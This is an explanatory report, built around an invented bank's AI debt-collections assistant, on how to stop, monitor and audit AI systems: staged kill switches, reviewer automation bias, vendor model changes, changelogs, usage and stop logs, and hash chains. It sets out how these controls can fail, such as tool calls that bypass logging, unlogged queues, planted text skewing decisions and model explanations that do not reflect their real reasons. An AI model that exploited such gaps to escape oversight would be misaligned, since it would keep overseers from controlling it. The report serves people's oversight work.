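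Collections falls between drafting and fraud screening. Most of the invented bank's customers can keep their existing terms for another day without much harm. But a customer who can't afford a payment due tomorrow needs an answer today, and so does someone whose plan the assistant has just changed. The Reserve Bank of India's June draft also proposed that customers be able to switch from an AI system to a person at any stage, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’*. A bank that already offers this has part of its fallback in place. A sudden rise in requests for a person is also a useful trigger, because it can reveal errors that the account figures don't.

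### False alarms

A sensitive trigger detects faults early but also goes off when nothing is wrong. The invented bank sends 16 full batches a day, so it makes 4,000 checks over 250 working days. If each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the bank averages 40 false alarms a year. Managers who had to halt all collections that often for no reason would soon raise the threshold or ignore the alarm.

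If the first alarm only slows the system, a false alarm does far less harm. One batch contains 30 customers instead of 120, and the other 90 wait a little longer. The bank can then require a second alarm before it does anything more drastic. Two false alarms in a row would happen less than once a year if they were independent, but they may not be, because an unusual morning file could trigger the alarm in every batch.

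Waiting for a second alarm also exposes fewer customers to a real fault if the first has already slowed the system. The extra batch contains 30 customers at the reduced size, compared with 120 at full size. The same calculation cannot be made for banks in general, because neither survey recorded how often their alarms sound or how many are false.

### Reviewers who agree too easily

The approval stage depends on reviewers overruling the system when it is wrong. They may instead accept its output without independent judgment, a tendency called automation bias. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 34 percent of respondents chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, ahead of badly aligned incentives, missing skills and unauthorised AI tools. That figure measures bankers' concern, not how often reviewers miss errors.

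Chabria told American Banker that a bank can't train this bias away and must design its systems to counter it. Wolters Kluwer recommends designing review steps to require some effort, holding people accountable for their decisions and rewarding quality as well as speed. In the invented example, the screen could show a reviewer the customer's income and debts and ask for a suitable instalment before it revealed the assistant's figure. This would take longer than clicking "approve", but the reviewer would have to form an opinion before seeing the assistant's.

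The bank can also measure how often reviewers approve wrong plans. Suppose managers plant 20 wrong plans among the genuine ones during a week, and reviewers approve 6. If reviewers miss real errors at the same rate, they would approve 9 plans in a batch of 30 wrong ones, and those 9 customers would get bad terms. The bank would then know that review reduces the harm but can't replace a stop. If a reviewer approves a planted plan, managers must remove it before it reaches an account.

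### Drills, and how few organisations hold them

The best available figures on drills come from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and risk professionals. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 of them across all industries. Only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Another 39 percent didn't know whether a documented process existed, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*.

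ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) found that 56 percent of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour. Among European respondents, 21 percent thought half an hour would be enough. Nobody timed a real stop to check these answers, and a confident answer can easily be wrong. If a manager at the invented bank promised to halt the assistant in 5 minutes, the plan changes would stop in that time, but the messages would take almost two hours longer.

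A useful drill starts before anyone has decided to stop the system. The bank can put wrong plans on a few test accounts without warning the shift, then record when the alarm sounds, when somebody gives the order and when the last action takes effect. It can use those times in the harm calculation and to identify which delay to work on. The department should also spend half a day running on its fallback, because staff listed as able to take over may have lost access to the account system or forgotten how to set a plan.

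Meghji wants banks to log every time someone overrides, throttles or shuts off a model, and why. After a year of drills and false alarms, the hypothetical bank could use this log to replace its guessed thresholds with tested ones.

### When stages get in the way

A serious argument for a single switch is that every stage gives managers something to discuss while the system keeps acting, and a manager who fears the disruption of a full stop will be tempted to choose the mildest measure. Knight Capital's staff spent critical minutes trying to repair a router that they should have disconnected. A plan with five triggers and five fallbacks also gives staff more software to maintain and more procedures to remember under pressure.

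Meghji's own warning about agents strengthens this objection. He says an agent might take a thousand bad actions in 20 seconds. At that rate, it could take 45,000 if detection took 15 minutes, and the manager's decision would then hardly matter. Only an automatic limit could act in time, and the limit on irreversible actions may have to be zero until a person approves them.

For slower systems, staged limits work only if staff slow the system before they discuss a full stop. Suppose the hypothetical bank hesitates for 40 minutes before stopping its assistant completely. At the original speed of 20 actions a minute, the assistant would take 800 more actions. With batches of 30, it would take about 160. Slowing the system reduces the harm from hesitation, but 160 actions are still too many if each could lead to a customer losing her home.

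Staff also don't have to go through the stages in order. The hypothetical bank's plan allows any supervisor to go directly to a full stop. It should also say that if staff can't identify the right stage within ten minutes, they stop the assistant and loosen the controls afterwards. That default suits collections, where a day's delay is usually easier to fix than a wrong repayment plan. It would be dangerous for fraud screening unless the substitute was already running.

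A small bank may not have four employees free to review plans, or a vendor willing to run the assistant without its actions taking effect. It could drop the three middle stages and keep the small batches, the automatic slowdown and the full stop. In the invented example, these three measures only require the vendor to accept a smaller file, and the small batches alone cut the damage from 1,520 actions to 480.

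## Vendor changes and what a changelog must record

A bank chooses its batch sizes, alarm thresholds and restart tests to suit the system it has tested. If the vendor then changes that system without telling the bank, the bank will be relying on settings and tests designed for an earlier version.

How much a vendor change matters depends on where the stop is. A boundary stop still works, because the bank's gateway can refuse every plan change whatever the vendor has altered. A stop command inside the vendor's software is less reliable, because one new message queue that doesn't check for the command leaves part of the service running. Staged limits are also less reliable, because a threshold based on last month's plans is poorly suited to a model the vendor installed this morning.

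### What can change under the same product name

The invented collections assistant could keep its name, its price and its screens while any of the following changed.

| What changes | Invented example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor moves to a newer model | The same customer gets a different plan |
| Instructions | The vendor rewrites the text that tells the model how to choose an instalment | Instalments rise or fall |
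| Safety filters | A stricter filter blocks messages that mention illness | Some customers hear nothing about their new plan |
| Retrieved documents | The vendor loads an old copy of the bank's hardship policy, which the assistant consults | Plans follow rules the bank has dropped |
| Tools | The vendor adds automated phone calls to text messages | Customers receive calls that the stop may not cover |
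| Permissions | The vendor lets a helper program read the customer file | Another copy of the data exists |
| Settings | The software retries a refused plan change 50 times instead of 3 | Refused changes keep coming back after a boundary stop |
| Subcontractors | The vendor sends messages through a different telephone company | The stop has to reach a company the bank has never heard of |

Only the first of these is a change to the model itself. If a bank asks its vendor whether the model has changed, the vendor can truthfully say no even if the instructions, the filter and the telephone company all changed that day.

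### Fixed versions, moving names and retirement dates

A snapshot is a version of a model that the provider doesn't change after release. An alias is a name that points to whichever version the provider currently prefers, so an application that uses one can receive a new model without any change to its code. Anthropic said in its 2025 documentation, *Models overview*, that it typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, and it recommended snapshots for production use.

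A model's name doesn't always show whether the vendor is using a fixed version or a pointer that can move to a newer one. Anthropic now says that "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version, because the company changed its naming with the 4.6 generation. It also says it doesn't update the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or the configuration behind an existing name. To know whether its vendor has fixed the version, a bank therefore needs the exact model name and the provider's naming rule for that generation.

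OpenAI's customers have had similar trouble. In *Clarification needed*, a post on the company's developer forum, a customer asked whether the short name "gpt-5-mini" would still work after the dated version shut down on 11 December 2026, and which model it would then point to. Another developer, replying to *Deprecation notice* on the same forum, complained that OpenAI had listed the short name "gpt-4-turbo" for shutdown but not the dated version behind it. These are individual complaints, but they come from people who build software on the models, and a bank that buys such software has less direct access to this information than they do.

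A bank can use a fixed model version only until the provider retires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026, the company announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later and less than 15 months after the date in the model's full name. The invented bank needs 12 weeks to test a replacement, so if it started on the day of the announcement, it would finish 24 days after the retirement. Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, so a bank that knows which model it depends on can begin testing before the formal notice.

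OpenAI also separates the announcement of a retirement from the shutdown, and promises to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation. Its notice periods can be much longer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 2 June 2026 that it would remove several image models on 1 December, 182 days later. In the meantime, it changed the recommended replacement from GPT-Image-2 to GPT-Image-2.6, which it released on 4 November. A firm that had spent the summer testing GPT-Image-2 had 27 days to consider the new recommendation before the shutdown.

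A company that hosts a model may retire it on a different date from the model's developer. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 on its own platform on 15 June 2026. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the model for removal from Snowflake's data platform on 1 May, 45 days earlier. Another hosting company, DigitalOcean, provides for 14 days' notice in its *Model Support Policy*. Anthropic emails customers that use a retiring model through its own interface, but it tells customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. In both cases the customer is the bank's vendor, so the bank learns only what the vendor passes on.

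Providers also differ in what happens on the day a model is retired. At Anthropic and Snowflake, requests for a retired model fail, so the vendor finds out immediately. Microsoft planned to upgrade some hosted GPT-4o systems automatically from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before that model's retirement, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a page from the announcement-tracking service Change Radar. An automatic upgrade avoids an outage, but a vendor that misses the announcement could unknowingly serve the bank a model that neither firm has tested. For a system that changes people's debts, a failed request is better than an automatic upgrade, as long as the bank has a fallback ready.

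### What a fixed version leaves open

Keeping the model version fixed controls only one item in the table. The vendor can still rewrite the instructions or replace the documents, which changes the text the model receives and therefore its responses.

The interface to a model can change even when the model does not. Many developers have used a setting called temperature to control how much a model's answers vary. Anthropic removed it, along with two related settings, from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and advises developers to guide the model through instructions instead. Suppose the invented vendor runs an older Claude model at a low temperature so that similar customers get similar plans. If it moves to the new interface, it must drop the setting, and the plans may vary more even though the model's name is the same.

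A new version can also bring changes unrelated to the quality of its answers. Anthropic watermarks text from Claude Fable 5.1 with a hidden pattern that identifies it as the model's, and customers receive the watermark without changing their requests. The company also requires 30-day data retention for this model unless it expressly authorises otherwise. If the invented vendor had promised the bank that its model provider would keep no customer data, switching to this model would break that promise, and testing the payment plans would not reveal the breach.

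### What a changelog entry must contain

A changelog is a dated record of every change to a system, with its version, reason and approval. AI providers publish their own, but mainly to tell developers about new features. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that on 2 November 2026 the company made outgoing phone calls available to every organisation that uses its Live API. A bank can learn from this that its vendor could now let an agent phone customers, but the vendor's changelog and the bank's own need to record whether the vendor has done so.

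Here is one entry for the invented collections assistant.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The instructions that the vendor's application sends to the model with each case |
| Old and new version | From Instructions 14 to Instructions 15, with the same fixed model version |
| Time it took effect | 13 October 2026, 18:40 UTC, for all the bank's customers at once |
| Author | The vendor's engineer, by name, at the request of the bank's collections department |
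| Reason | Some plans ran longer than the bank's limit of 24 months |
| Tests | 200 fixed cases on 12 October: 184 plans the same, 12 shortened as intended, 4 small differences, which is the usual number |
| Approval | The head of collections, 12 October. The change was too small to need a full new validation |
| Affected uses | Plan changes and messages |
| Way back | The vendor can restore Instructions 14 in 15 minutes and rehearsed this on 12 October. Plans already set stay as they are |
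| Notice received | 28 September, 15 days before the change |

Each entry must give the time and time zone of the change as well as the date. Suppose the vendor had made a faulty change at 10:00, an hour into the run. The assistant would have set 720 plans under the old instructions and would set the other 1,280 under the new ones. If the entry gave only the date, staff would have to check all 2,000 plans instead of just the 1,280 set after the change. Vendors often introduce a change gradually, starting with a few customers. The entry then needs the times the change started and finished, and a way to tell which customers got which version.

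The reason given for a change should be specific enough that someone could later judge whether the change achieved it. "Performance improvements" is too vague. The notice field is easy to leave out because it has no technical use, but after a year the bank can use it to check whether the vendor keeps to the notice period in the contract.

The vendor has to supply most of this information, since the bank can't see who edited the instructions or when. But the bank should keep its own copy and add the fields that only it can fill in, such as its approval and the affected uses. The bank also makes its own changes. If the collections department began including customers with larger debts in the morning file, the plans would change and the vendor's log would not show why.

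### Changes to the stop itself

A bank can lose its kill switch through a series of reasonable changes. An engineer who wants fewer sign-in failures extends the life of the assistant's access token from 5 minutes to 60, which can delay a stop by another 55 minutes. The vendor adds a second message queue for evenings, and nobody connects it to the stop command. A supervisor with authority to order a stop leaves the bank, and the vendor's list still has her name instead of her successor's.

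None of these looks like a change to an AI system, and an ordinary changelog for the model would omit them all. The log should therefore cover the gateway's rules, the token's lifetime, the address and signing key for the stop command, the list of people who may use it, and every queue and schedule it is supposed to reach. Each entry should also record how long a stop took in drills before and after the change. If stopping takes longer after the change, the bank can decide whether to reject the change or accept the delay.

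### The Reserve Bank of India's paragraphs on change

The Reserve Bank of India released its draft guidance on model risk on 24 June 2026 and took comments until 24 July. The Reserve Bank of India set out its proposals on changes in short numbered paragraphs:

- An institution should make every change in a controlled way across the whole enterprise, and be able to recover from a failed change or an unexpected result (paragraph 39).
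- It should first document the likely impact, including whether the model still suits its purpose (paragraph 40).
- It should keep a comprehensive log of changes, versions and approvals (paragraph 41).
- It should define what counts as a material change, which sends the model back for validation and approval (paragraph 42).
- For important third-party AI models, it should consider the risk that a provider's update alters the model's behaviour or capabilities (paragraph 53).
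- For models that update automatically, it should define what may update, justify this strictly, check data quality more closely and monitor the model more often (paragraph 56).

The draft applied all its general provisions to third-party models, but an institution can't assess the impact of a change in advance if it learns of the change afterwards. Paragraph 53 recognised that providers make such updates but asked the institution only to consider the risk. The draft's list of terms for contracts with providers included access to technical documentation and audit rights, but not advance notice of changes. A lender that wanted to follow paragraph 40 for a vendor-hosted system would have had to negotiate for that notice.

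The central bank issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. Mint and Kumari describe a text less strict than the draft, but neither reports whether it kept the paragraphs on impact assessments, change logs and provider updates, so a lender shouldn't rely on the draft's wording or numbering. Some reported changes affect the changelog. The draft would have required institutions to keep a model's documentation for at least ten years after retiring it. According to Mint, the final version lets each institution set its own period based on the model's risk and its legal and audit needs, and sets no deadline for adoption.

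The definition of a model is narrower than in the June draft, which included decision-based rules and interfaces if they materially affected decisions. The final guidance excludes systems that follow fixed rules without any statistical or similar technique, though institutions must still govern the important ones appropriately. A gateway with an on-off switch for each agent is probably such a system, so the definition would allow an institution to keep a thorough changelog for its models that omits the switch used to stop them.

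### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A bank can look for silent changes by repeatedly giving the system the same test cases. The invented bank could write 200 imaginary customers, store the plan that the assistant gave each one when the bank approved the assistant, and submit the same customers every working day. At 12 plans a minute, a test that starts at 8:40 finishes before the real run begins at 9:00. Because the customers never change, a lasting change in the plans must come from the system. The test doesn't require access to the model. Kumari reports that the final Indian guidance lets institutions validate third-party models by testing outputs against set benchmarks and checking their stability, and the bank can use the same results for that validation.

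The bank can't treat every difference as a sign of a vendor change, because many models give slightly different answers to the same question. Suppose that in normal operation each test plan has a 2 percent chance of differing from the stored one. An average of 4 of the 200 plans will differ each morning. If the bank investigates whenever 10 or more differ, and the plans vary independently, chance alone will cause about two investigations in a year of 250 working days. An update that made 10 percent of the plans differ would trigger an investigation on more than 99 mornings out of 100.

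A small change is much harder to catch. If the update raised the share from 2 to 4 percent, the test would reach the threshold on only about 28 mornings in 100. That 2-point increase is the same size as the fault in the earlier example of slow drift. The bank can improve its chances by checking which cases differ, because a real change tends to affect the same customers each morning, while random variation affects different ones. By chance, some customer in the set would differ three mornings in a row only about once in two and a half years, so a run that long is worth a call to the vendor.

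Messages need a different comparison, because two messages can say the same thing in different words. A program can extract the amount, the date and the length of the plan from each message and compare those with the account. Staff can read a few more messages each week to check their tone.

The test can catch changes late or miss them. If the vendor makes a change at 10:00, the bank won't see it until the next morning, after the assistant has set the remaining 1,280 plans. Test customers who all have the same surname or live at the bank's address may not exercise the software as real ones do. The bank also needs cases for rare situations, such as a customer who has just lost her job, since an update can leave ordinary plans unchanged and ruin the unusual ones. The test can't identify which component changed, but a changed result gives the bank a reason to check the changelog. If the log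 has no entry for the past day, the bank can ask the vendor what changed in that time.

The vendor can answer part of that question from the provider's records. Anthropic, for example, lets customers export their usage by model and API key, so the vendor could see whether its account had started using a different model. It could see this for a single bank only if it used a separate key for each client, which is another reason for a bank to ask for its own key.

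### When going back works as a partial stop

Returning to an earlier version leaves the system running but removes the latest change. It suits a fault that began with a known change, when the old version worked well and is still available. In the invented example, the vendor could restore Instructions 14 in 15 minutes, and customers would keep getting plans that afternoon. The bank should still close its interface during those 15 minutes, because at 12 changes a minute the system would otherwise produce 180 more faulty plans. It should then run the 200 cases before reopening the interface.

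Restoring an earlier version can make a fault worse when staff don't know the cause. Knight Capital's technicians removed new code that was working and so spread the fault to seven more servers. Components such as the model and its instructions also depend on each other. If the vendor wrote new instructions for a new model and then restores only the old model, the assistant runs on a combination that nobody has tested. The changelog should record which versions ran together, so that the vendor can restore the whole set.

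Sometimes the earlier version is no longer available to the customer. Anthropic says it will preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but requests for them currently fail. How long the vendor has to switch back depends on when it moves to the new model. If the invented vendor used Claude Opus 4.5 and moved to its replacement on 23 December 2026, it would have 30 days to switch back, but if it waited until 20 January, it would have only two. Faults that affect only month-end payments would then probably appear too late for the vendor to switch back, and the bank would need its fallback instead.

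### Security updates that cannot wait

Vendors have a good reason to make some changes without notice. Suppose someone discovers that a certain customer reply makes the invented assistant reveal other people's debts. If the vendor gave its forty client banks 15 days' notice of the repair, the weakness would stay open for that time and the notice might alert attackers to it. If the vendor waited for each bank to complete a 12-week test, every bank would stay exposed until the slowest had finished, at least where they all share one copy of the software. Providers also reserve this freedom with whole models. OpenAI can shorten its usual notice before retiring a model if safety or compliance concerns require it, according to the independent guide *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*.

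A bank can accept that argument and still object when a vendor combines urgent repairs with other changes. A security repair may need to go out within the hour, but a new way of choosing instalments doesn't, and releasing them together makes the bank accept an untested change to get the urgent one. Banks have already asked vendors to release AI features separately from other updates. A repair can also change decisions by itself, as a stricter filter would if it blocked every message about illness.

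The contract can list in advance the components that the vendor may update immediately, in the spirit of the Indian draft's paragraph on automatic updates. It can also require a changelog entry at the moment of the change, with the technical details to follow once every client is safe. The bank then runs its 200 test cases, which take 17 minutes, and can slow the assistant to 30 customers a batch until it has the results. If an update arrives with no explanation, the bank can do the same while it waits for one.

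## What a usage record must capture

The invented bank's morning test can reveal that the assistant has changed, but staff then need usage records to find the customers who got the changed plans. Usage records are log entries that show who or what used the system, with which input and version, and what followed. The bank also needs them to prove that a stop worked, whoever carried it out.

Most software already writes logs, but programmers usually design them for finding faults. Tallam distinguishes these logs from evidence, which an auditor or regulator may have to interpret long afterwards with only some of the records. An entry that reads "message sent, 10:02" may be enough for a programmer, but an auditor who has only that entry can't tell who received the message, what was in it or whether anybody had allowed it.

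### A message sent after the stop

The table shows the fictional bank's record of one text message. The vendor's messaging service sent it to the 500th customer in the morning file on 14 October 2026, two and a half minutes after the bank ordered a stop. All times are in UTC.

| Field | What an investigator can find out | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Whether the message left before or after the stop | 10:02:30 |
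| Case identifier | Which other entries belong to this case, and whether one is missing | Case C-0500, entries 5 and 6 |
| User and agent | Under whose authority the software acted | The collections department, through the assistant, to the vendor's messaging service |
| Purpose | Whether the bank had allowed this use | To tell a customer about a new payment plan |
| Input | What the model had to work with | Row 500 of the morning file: $2,400 overdue |
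| Documents retrieved | Which policy the assistant consulted | Hardship policy, version of 1 September |
| Model and settings | Which version to test again | The provider's fixed version, with Instructions 15 and the vendor's standard settings |
| Tool call | What the assistant asked other software to do | "Send text message", with the phone number and the text |
| Output | What the customer read | "Your new plan is $200 a month for 12 months", written at 09:41:50 |
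| Approval | Who accepted the risk | Nobody checked this message. The head of collections approved Instructions 15 on 12 October |
| Action | What the system did | Sent one text message |
| Result | Whether the action took effect | The telephone company confirmed delivery at 10:02:34 |
| Affected customer | Who may need a correction | The customer's internal number at the bank |
| Stop in force | Whether the system should have been idle | Stop order 7, issued at 10:00:00 |

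The model wrote the text more than 18 minutes before the stop, so cutting off the model at 10:00 would not have prevented this message. If the record didn't include a separate time for the output, an investigator might blame the model provider for a delay at the vendor. The messaging service can't fill in the last row because it had not yet received notice of the stop. The bank adds that row when it compares the message with its own record of the order.

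The record combines two entries, one from just before the software sent the message and one from just after. If the software crashes halfway through an action, the second entry will be missing, and staff will know which action to investigate. With only a single entry at the end, a crash would leave no record of a message that had already been sent. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes the same two-entry practice for a group of agents that checked the identities of consumer credit applicants. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) also proposes a separate entry for errors.

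The entry for user and agent gives every step in the chain of authority, as Tallam's design requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They describe growing support for agents that identify themselves as agents acting for a person, instead of signing in as that person. If the assistant had used an employee's account, the log would name the employee, even if they had been away at the time.

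Guda and colleagues' deployment shows why a usage record should include the policy document's version. Compliance staff had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but nobody had yet approved the new policy document for the agents' use. So the agents kept applying the old policy and put these applicants through a check they no longer needed. The system's monitoring missed the problem, but internal auditors found it. If the record of each case includes the policy version and the time the agent retrieved it, staff can list the affected applicants with one search.

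A technical log is most likely to lack the approval entry. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions aren't enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, similarly argues that an organisation chart isn't enough to prove human oversight. It wants companies that offer one to record the reviewer's name and authority, what should prompt the reviewer to intervene and whom the reviewer can turn to.

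In the hypothetical bank's approval stage, an employee takes about two minutes to check a plan. The record should include when the reviewer opened the case, what was on her screen and when she decided. A week of four-second approvals would be a warning, even if every box was ticked.

### The record of the stop

A stop needs a record of its own, because the people who investigate it will ask about the order as well as the system.

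| Part of the stop record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The shift supervisor checked 20 new plans and found 6 with the wrong instalment |
| Order | Stop order 7, 10:00:00: halt everything the assistant does for this bank |
| Person | The shift supervisor, by name |
| Time each component received the order | Bank's gateway 10:00:01, vendor's plan software 10:00:58, vendor's connection to the model provider 10:01:57, messaging service 10:05:02 |
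| Last action | Last plan change 10:00:00, last message 10:05:00. The gateway refused 11 later attempts to change a plan |
| Work in flight | The vendor holds 1,280 plan changes, 1,480 messages and the results of 30 model requests |
| Restart | 16 October, 09:00, at first without effect on customers. The heads of collections and risk approved it. The vendor deleted the held tasks after the bank had copied them |

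The record must show when each component received the stop order, to distinguish an order that arrived late from one that the component failed to act on. The messaging service sent 40 messages after 10:00, but it didn't receive the order until 10:05:02 and sent nothing afterwards, so the vendor needs to forward the order faster. If the service had received the order at 10:01 and kept sending for another four minutes, the fault would be in the service itself, probably because it didn't check for a stop order before each message.

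The last action is hard to establish from a log alone. If the log has no entries after 10:05, the messaging service may have been idle, or it may have kept sending messages without logging them. Tallam insists that a record system must distinguish between a missing entry and an event that didn't happen. One way is to have each stopped component write a short entry every minute confirming that it is running and has work waiting but is doing none of it. If those entries also end, staff know they can no longer tell what the component is doing and should treat the stop as unconfirmed.

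The trigger and the restart are easy to leave out of the record because they happen just before and just after the emergency. But the bank needs the trigger entry to calculate how long it took to detect the fault. The restart entry should explain what happened to the held tasks, because otherwise nobody can later rule out that the vendor released 1,480 old messages by mistake.

### Messages between agents

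Some systems divide a case among several agents, and a mistake can arise when one passes its work to the next. Guda and colleagues describe a kind of system in which one agent retrieves documents, another draws conclusions from them and a third combines the results into a decision. They argue that an institution should treat the messages between agents, not the calls to the model, as its main unit of evidence, because auditors have to know which document contributed which factor to the outcome and a record of the final call alone doesn't contain this.

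Suppose the hypothetical assistant asks a helper program for a customer's income, and the helper replies "600". The figure is in dollars a week, but the assistant reads it as dollars a month and sets an instalment that is far too low. Neither program made an arithmetic error. Staff who looked only at the final request to the model would find a reasonable plan for someone earning $600 a month. They would need the message between the two programs to see that the figure had no unit.

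The case for a message log is weaker if the vendor keeps the complete text of every model call, because the "600" will also appear there, in the assistant's input. The log is still useful because it identifies the sender, and because a helper may be an ordinary program that never calls a model. It would add very little for a chatbot that sends each question to a single model.

The evidence is an account of one deployment by people who worked on it. The records behind the account are confidential, and their published software runs on synthetic data, so outsiders can check the method but not what happened in the deployment. A bank that buys a vendor-hosted system can't log messages between programs on the vendor's machines, so it has to ask for them in the contract.

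### Joining the logs of three firms

Three firms hold parts of the record for the 500th customer. The bank's gateway has the plan change, the vendor has the queue and the message, and the model provider has the requests for a plan and for a text. An investigator can put these parts together only if they share an identifier.

In the first version of Guda and colleagues' system, the logs of the agents' tools didn't include the case number, so an auditor who started from an applicant's case couldn't reliably find the checks behind the decision. The engineers then required every tool call to carry the case number. This let auditors reconstruct the whole chain of tool calls from that number alone, but the engineers had to alter and retest every existing tool. A bank can avoid much of that work by asking for the case number to be included before the vendor builds the connection.

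The identifier should be a meaningless code such as C-0500, not an account number, because it will be passed to companies that don't need to know who the customer is. If the model provider can't accept the bank's code, the vendor can store the provider's own request number beside it. Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that directs the agents, responsible for keeping logs consistent across organisations. In the invented example, the vendor runs this layer and is also the firm most likely to be at fault for a late message. The bank should therefore receive its own copy of the vendor's entries throughout the day, rather than ask for them after an incident.

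Without the gateway's log, the bank can still find the new plans in its account system, but it has no record of the 11 refused attempts. If the provider's log is missing, the bank has to rely on the vendor to say which model version wrote the message.

Losing the vendor's log is worse. Suppose the entries from 10:00 to noon are gone, and nobody can confirm when the messages stopped. The bank knows from earlier entries that 480 messages had left by 10:00, and the service sends 8 a minute, so at most 960 more could have left by noon. The bank has to treat all 960 customers as possible recipients, although only 40 received a message. It can still rule out everyone further down the file.

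Tallam designed the records so that investigators can set such a limit when some are missing, and tested this on a thousand simulated workflows. The reconstruction from partial records never excluded an action that had taken place. But the simulated agents left a record of everything they did, and a real vendor's software may not.

The clocks used for the logs also need to match. If the vendor's clock were three minutes slow, the message to the 500th customer would appear to have left at 09:59:30, before the stop. Of the 40 late messages, 24 would appear to have been sent before the order, and the vendor would seem to have taken two minutes to stop instead of five. Computers can correct their clocks automatically against a shared time service, and each firm should log the size of its last correction.

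Investigators can use the stop command to check the clocks, because the bank logs when it sends the command and the vendor logs when it arrives. If the vendor's log shows the command arriving at 09:57:02, almost three minutes before the bank's log shows it being sent, at least one clock is wrong and the two differ by about three minutes. Within a single firm's log, numbering the entries preserves their order even if the clock jumps.

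### What a hash chain detects

After an incident, the firm that keeps the log may have a reason to alter it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two texts with the same fingerprint.

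In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, record i is the entry at position i in the log, and h(i) is that entry's fingerprint. The first entry has no earlier fingerprint to use, so it uses an agreed starting value.

If someone at the vendor changes the time of the 500th customer's message from 10:02:30 to 09:59:30, the fingerprint of that entry changes, and so does every later one, because each fingerprint depends on the one before it. Anyone who kept a later fingerprint from before the alteration can recalculate the chain and find that the saved fingerprint no longer matches. The same check also detects whether someone has deleted, inserted or moved an entry.

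A chain that only the vendor holds offers little protection, because the vendor could alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, so somebody else has to keep a copy. The vendor could send its latest fingerprint to the bank once a minute, which takes a few dozen characters and reveals nothing about the customers. It could then secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last fingerprint it sent. In Tallam's design, the program that makes each decision also signs the record of it, so an intruder who reaches only the stored log can't forge a new entry. When staff find an honest mistake, they leave the original entry unchanged and add a correction that refers to it.

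A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. If the vendor has forgotten an old messaging queue that writes no entries, the chain will still be intact without any record of the queue's activity. Numbering the entries doesn't help, since software assigns a number only when it writes an entry. Guda and colleagues prove mathematically that their audit check passes a case only if the case followed all their rules, but the proof assumes that every tool call goes through the program that writes the log. They describe tool calls that bypass this program as the dominant practical failure, and when that happens the check could pass a case that broke the rules. They also acknowledge that a fully reconstructed case may contain a wrong decision.

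To find unlogged events, the bank needs a count from somebody who didn't write the log. The telephone company charges for each message, so its bill is a good source. If the vendor's log has 520 messages and the bill has 530, ten messages bypassed the log. For plan changes, the bank can compare the gateway's log with the account system at the end of each day. Both comparisons take little effort and are more useful for this purpose than stronger cryptography.

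### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and the effect of the documents it retrieved. Yu similarly wants the record to show why an agent decided to act. Many models can produce a written explanation, but it may not give the actual reason for the decision.

A model's explanation of its plan is more text from the same model, which may have learned to write explanations that sound right for a given plan, whatever led to the plan. A person can also misreport her own motives, but her manager can question her and compare her answer with other things she has done. A bank can do something similar with a model if it has kept the input, documents, version and settings.

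Suppose the assistant's explanation for choosing $200 a month is that the customer's income had risen. Staff can resubmit the case with the old income and everything else unchanged, repeating this ten times because the answers vary slightly. If the plan still comes back as $200 every time, the rise in income probably didn't decide it. They can then remove the hardship policy or change the customer's age. These tests measure what affects the result, which an explanation doesn't, though they don't reveal everything that happened inside the model. Staff should run them soon after an incident, because they can't repeat the case once the provider retires that version of the model.

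Guda and colleagues propose another check, which compares the factors in the case record with those the policy calls for. A mismatch would expose planted text that had pushed a decision away from the policy. They concede the check would miss planted text that led to a result the policy allows.

The explanation is still worth keeping because staff can use it to choose which factor to test first, and it may show that the model misread a document. It should have a label such as "text generated by the model", so that nobody later copies it into a letter to a customer as the bank's own reason.

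### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct logging duties. The law's text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation.

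Article 12 gives a minimum list of log contents only for certain biometric systems. The list includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. For a high-risk credit system, the provider must decide which events are relevant. The engineering guide *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each result and information about how the model produced it, which would help staff find the inputs behind bad behaviour and notice drift. This is a sensible reading of Article 12, but it isn't part of the law.

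Under Article 26(6), the company that uses the system has its own duty to keep the automatically generated logs, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

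This duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". In the invented example, the bank controls the gateway's log but not the messaging service's. If the assistant were a high-risk system, the bank could keep every log the duty covers and still be unable to show when the last message left. If the vendor sends the bank a copy of its entries, the bank has the evidence and presumably must keep that copy.

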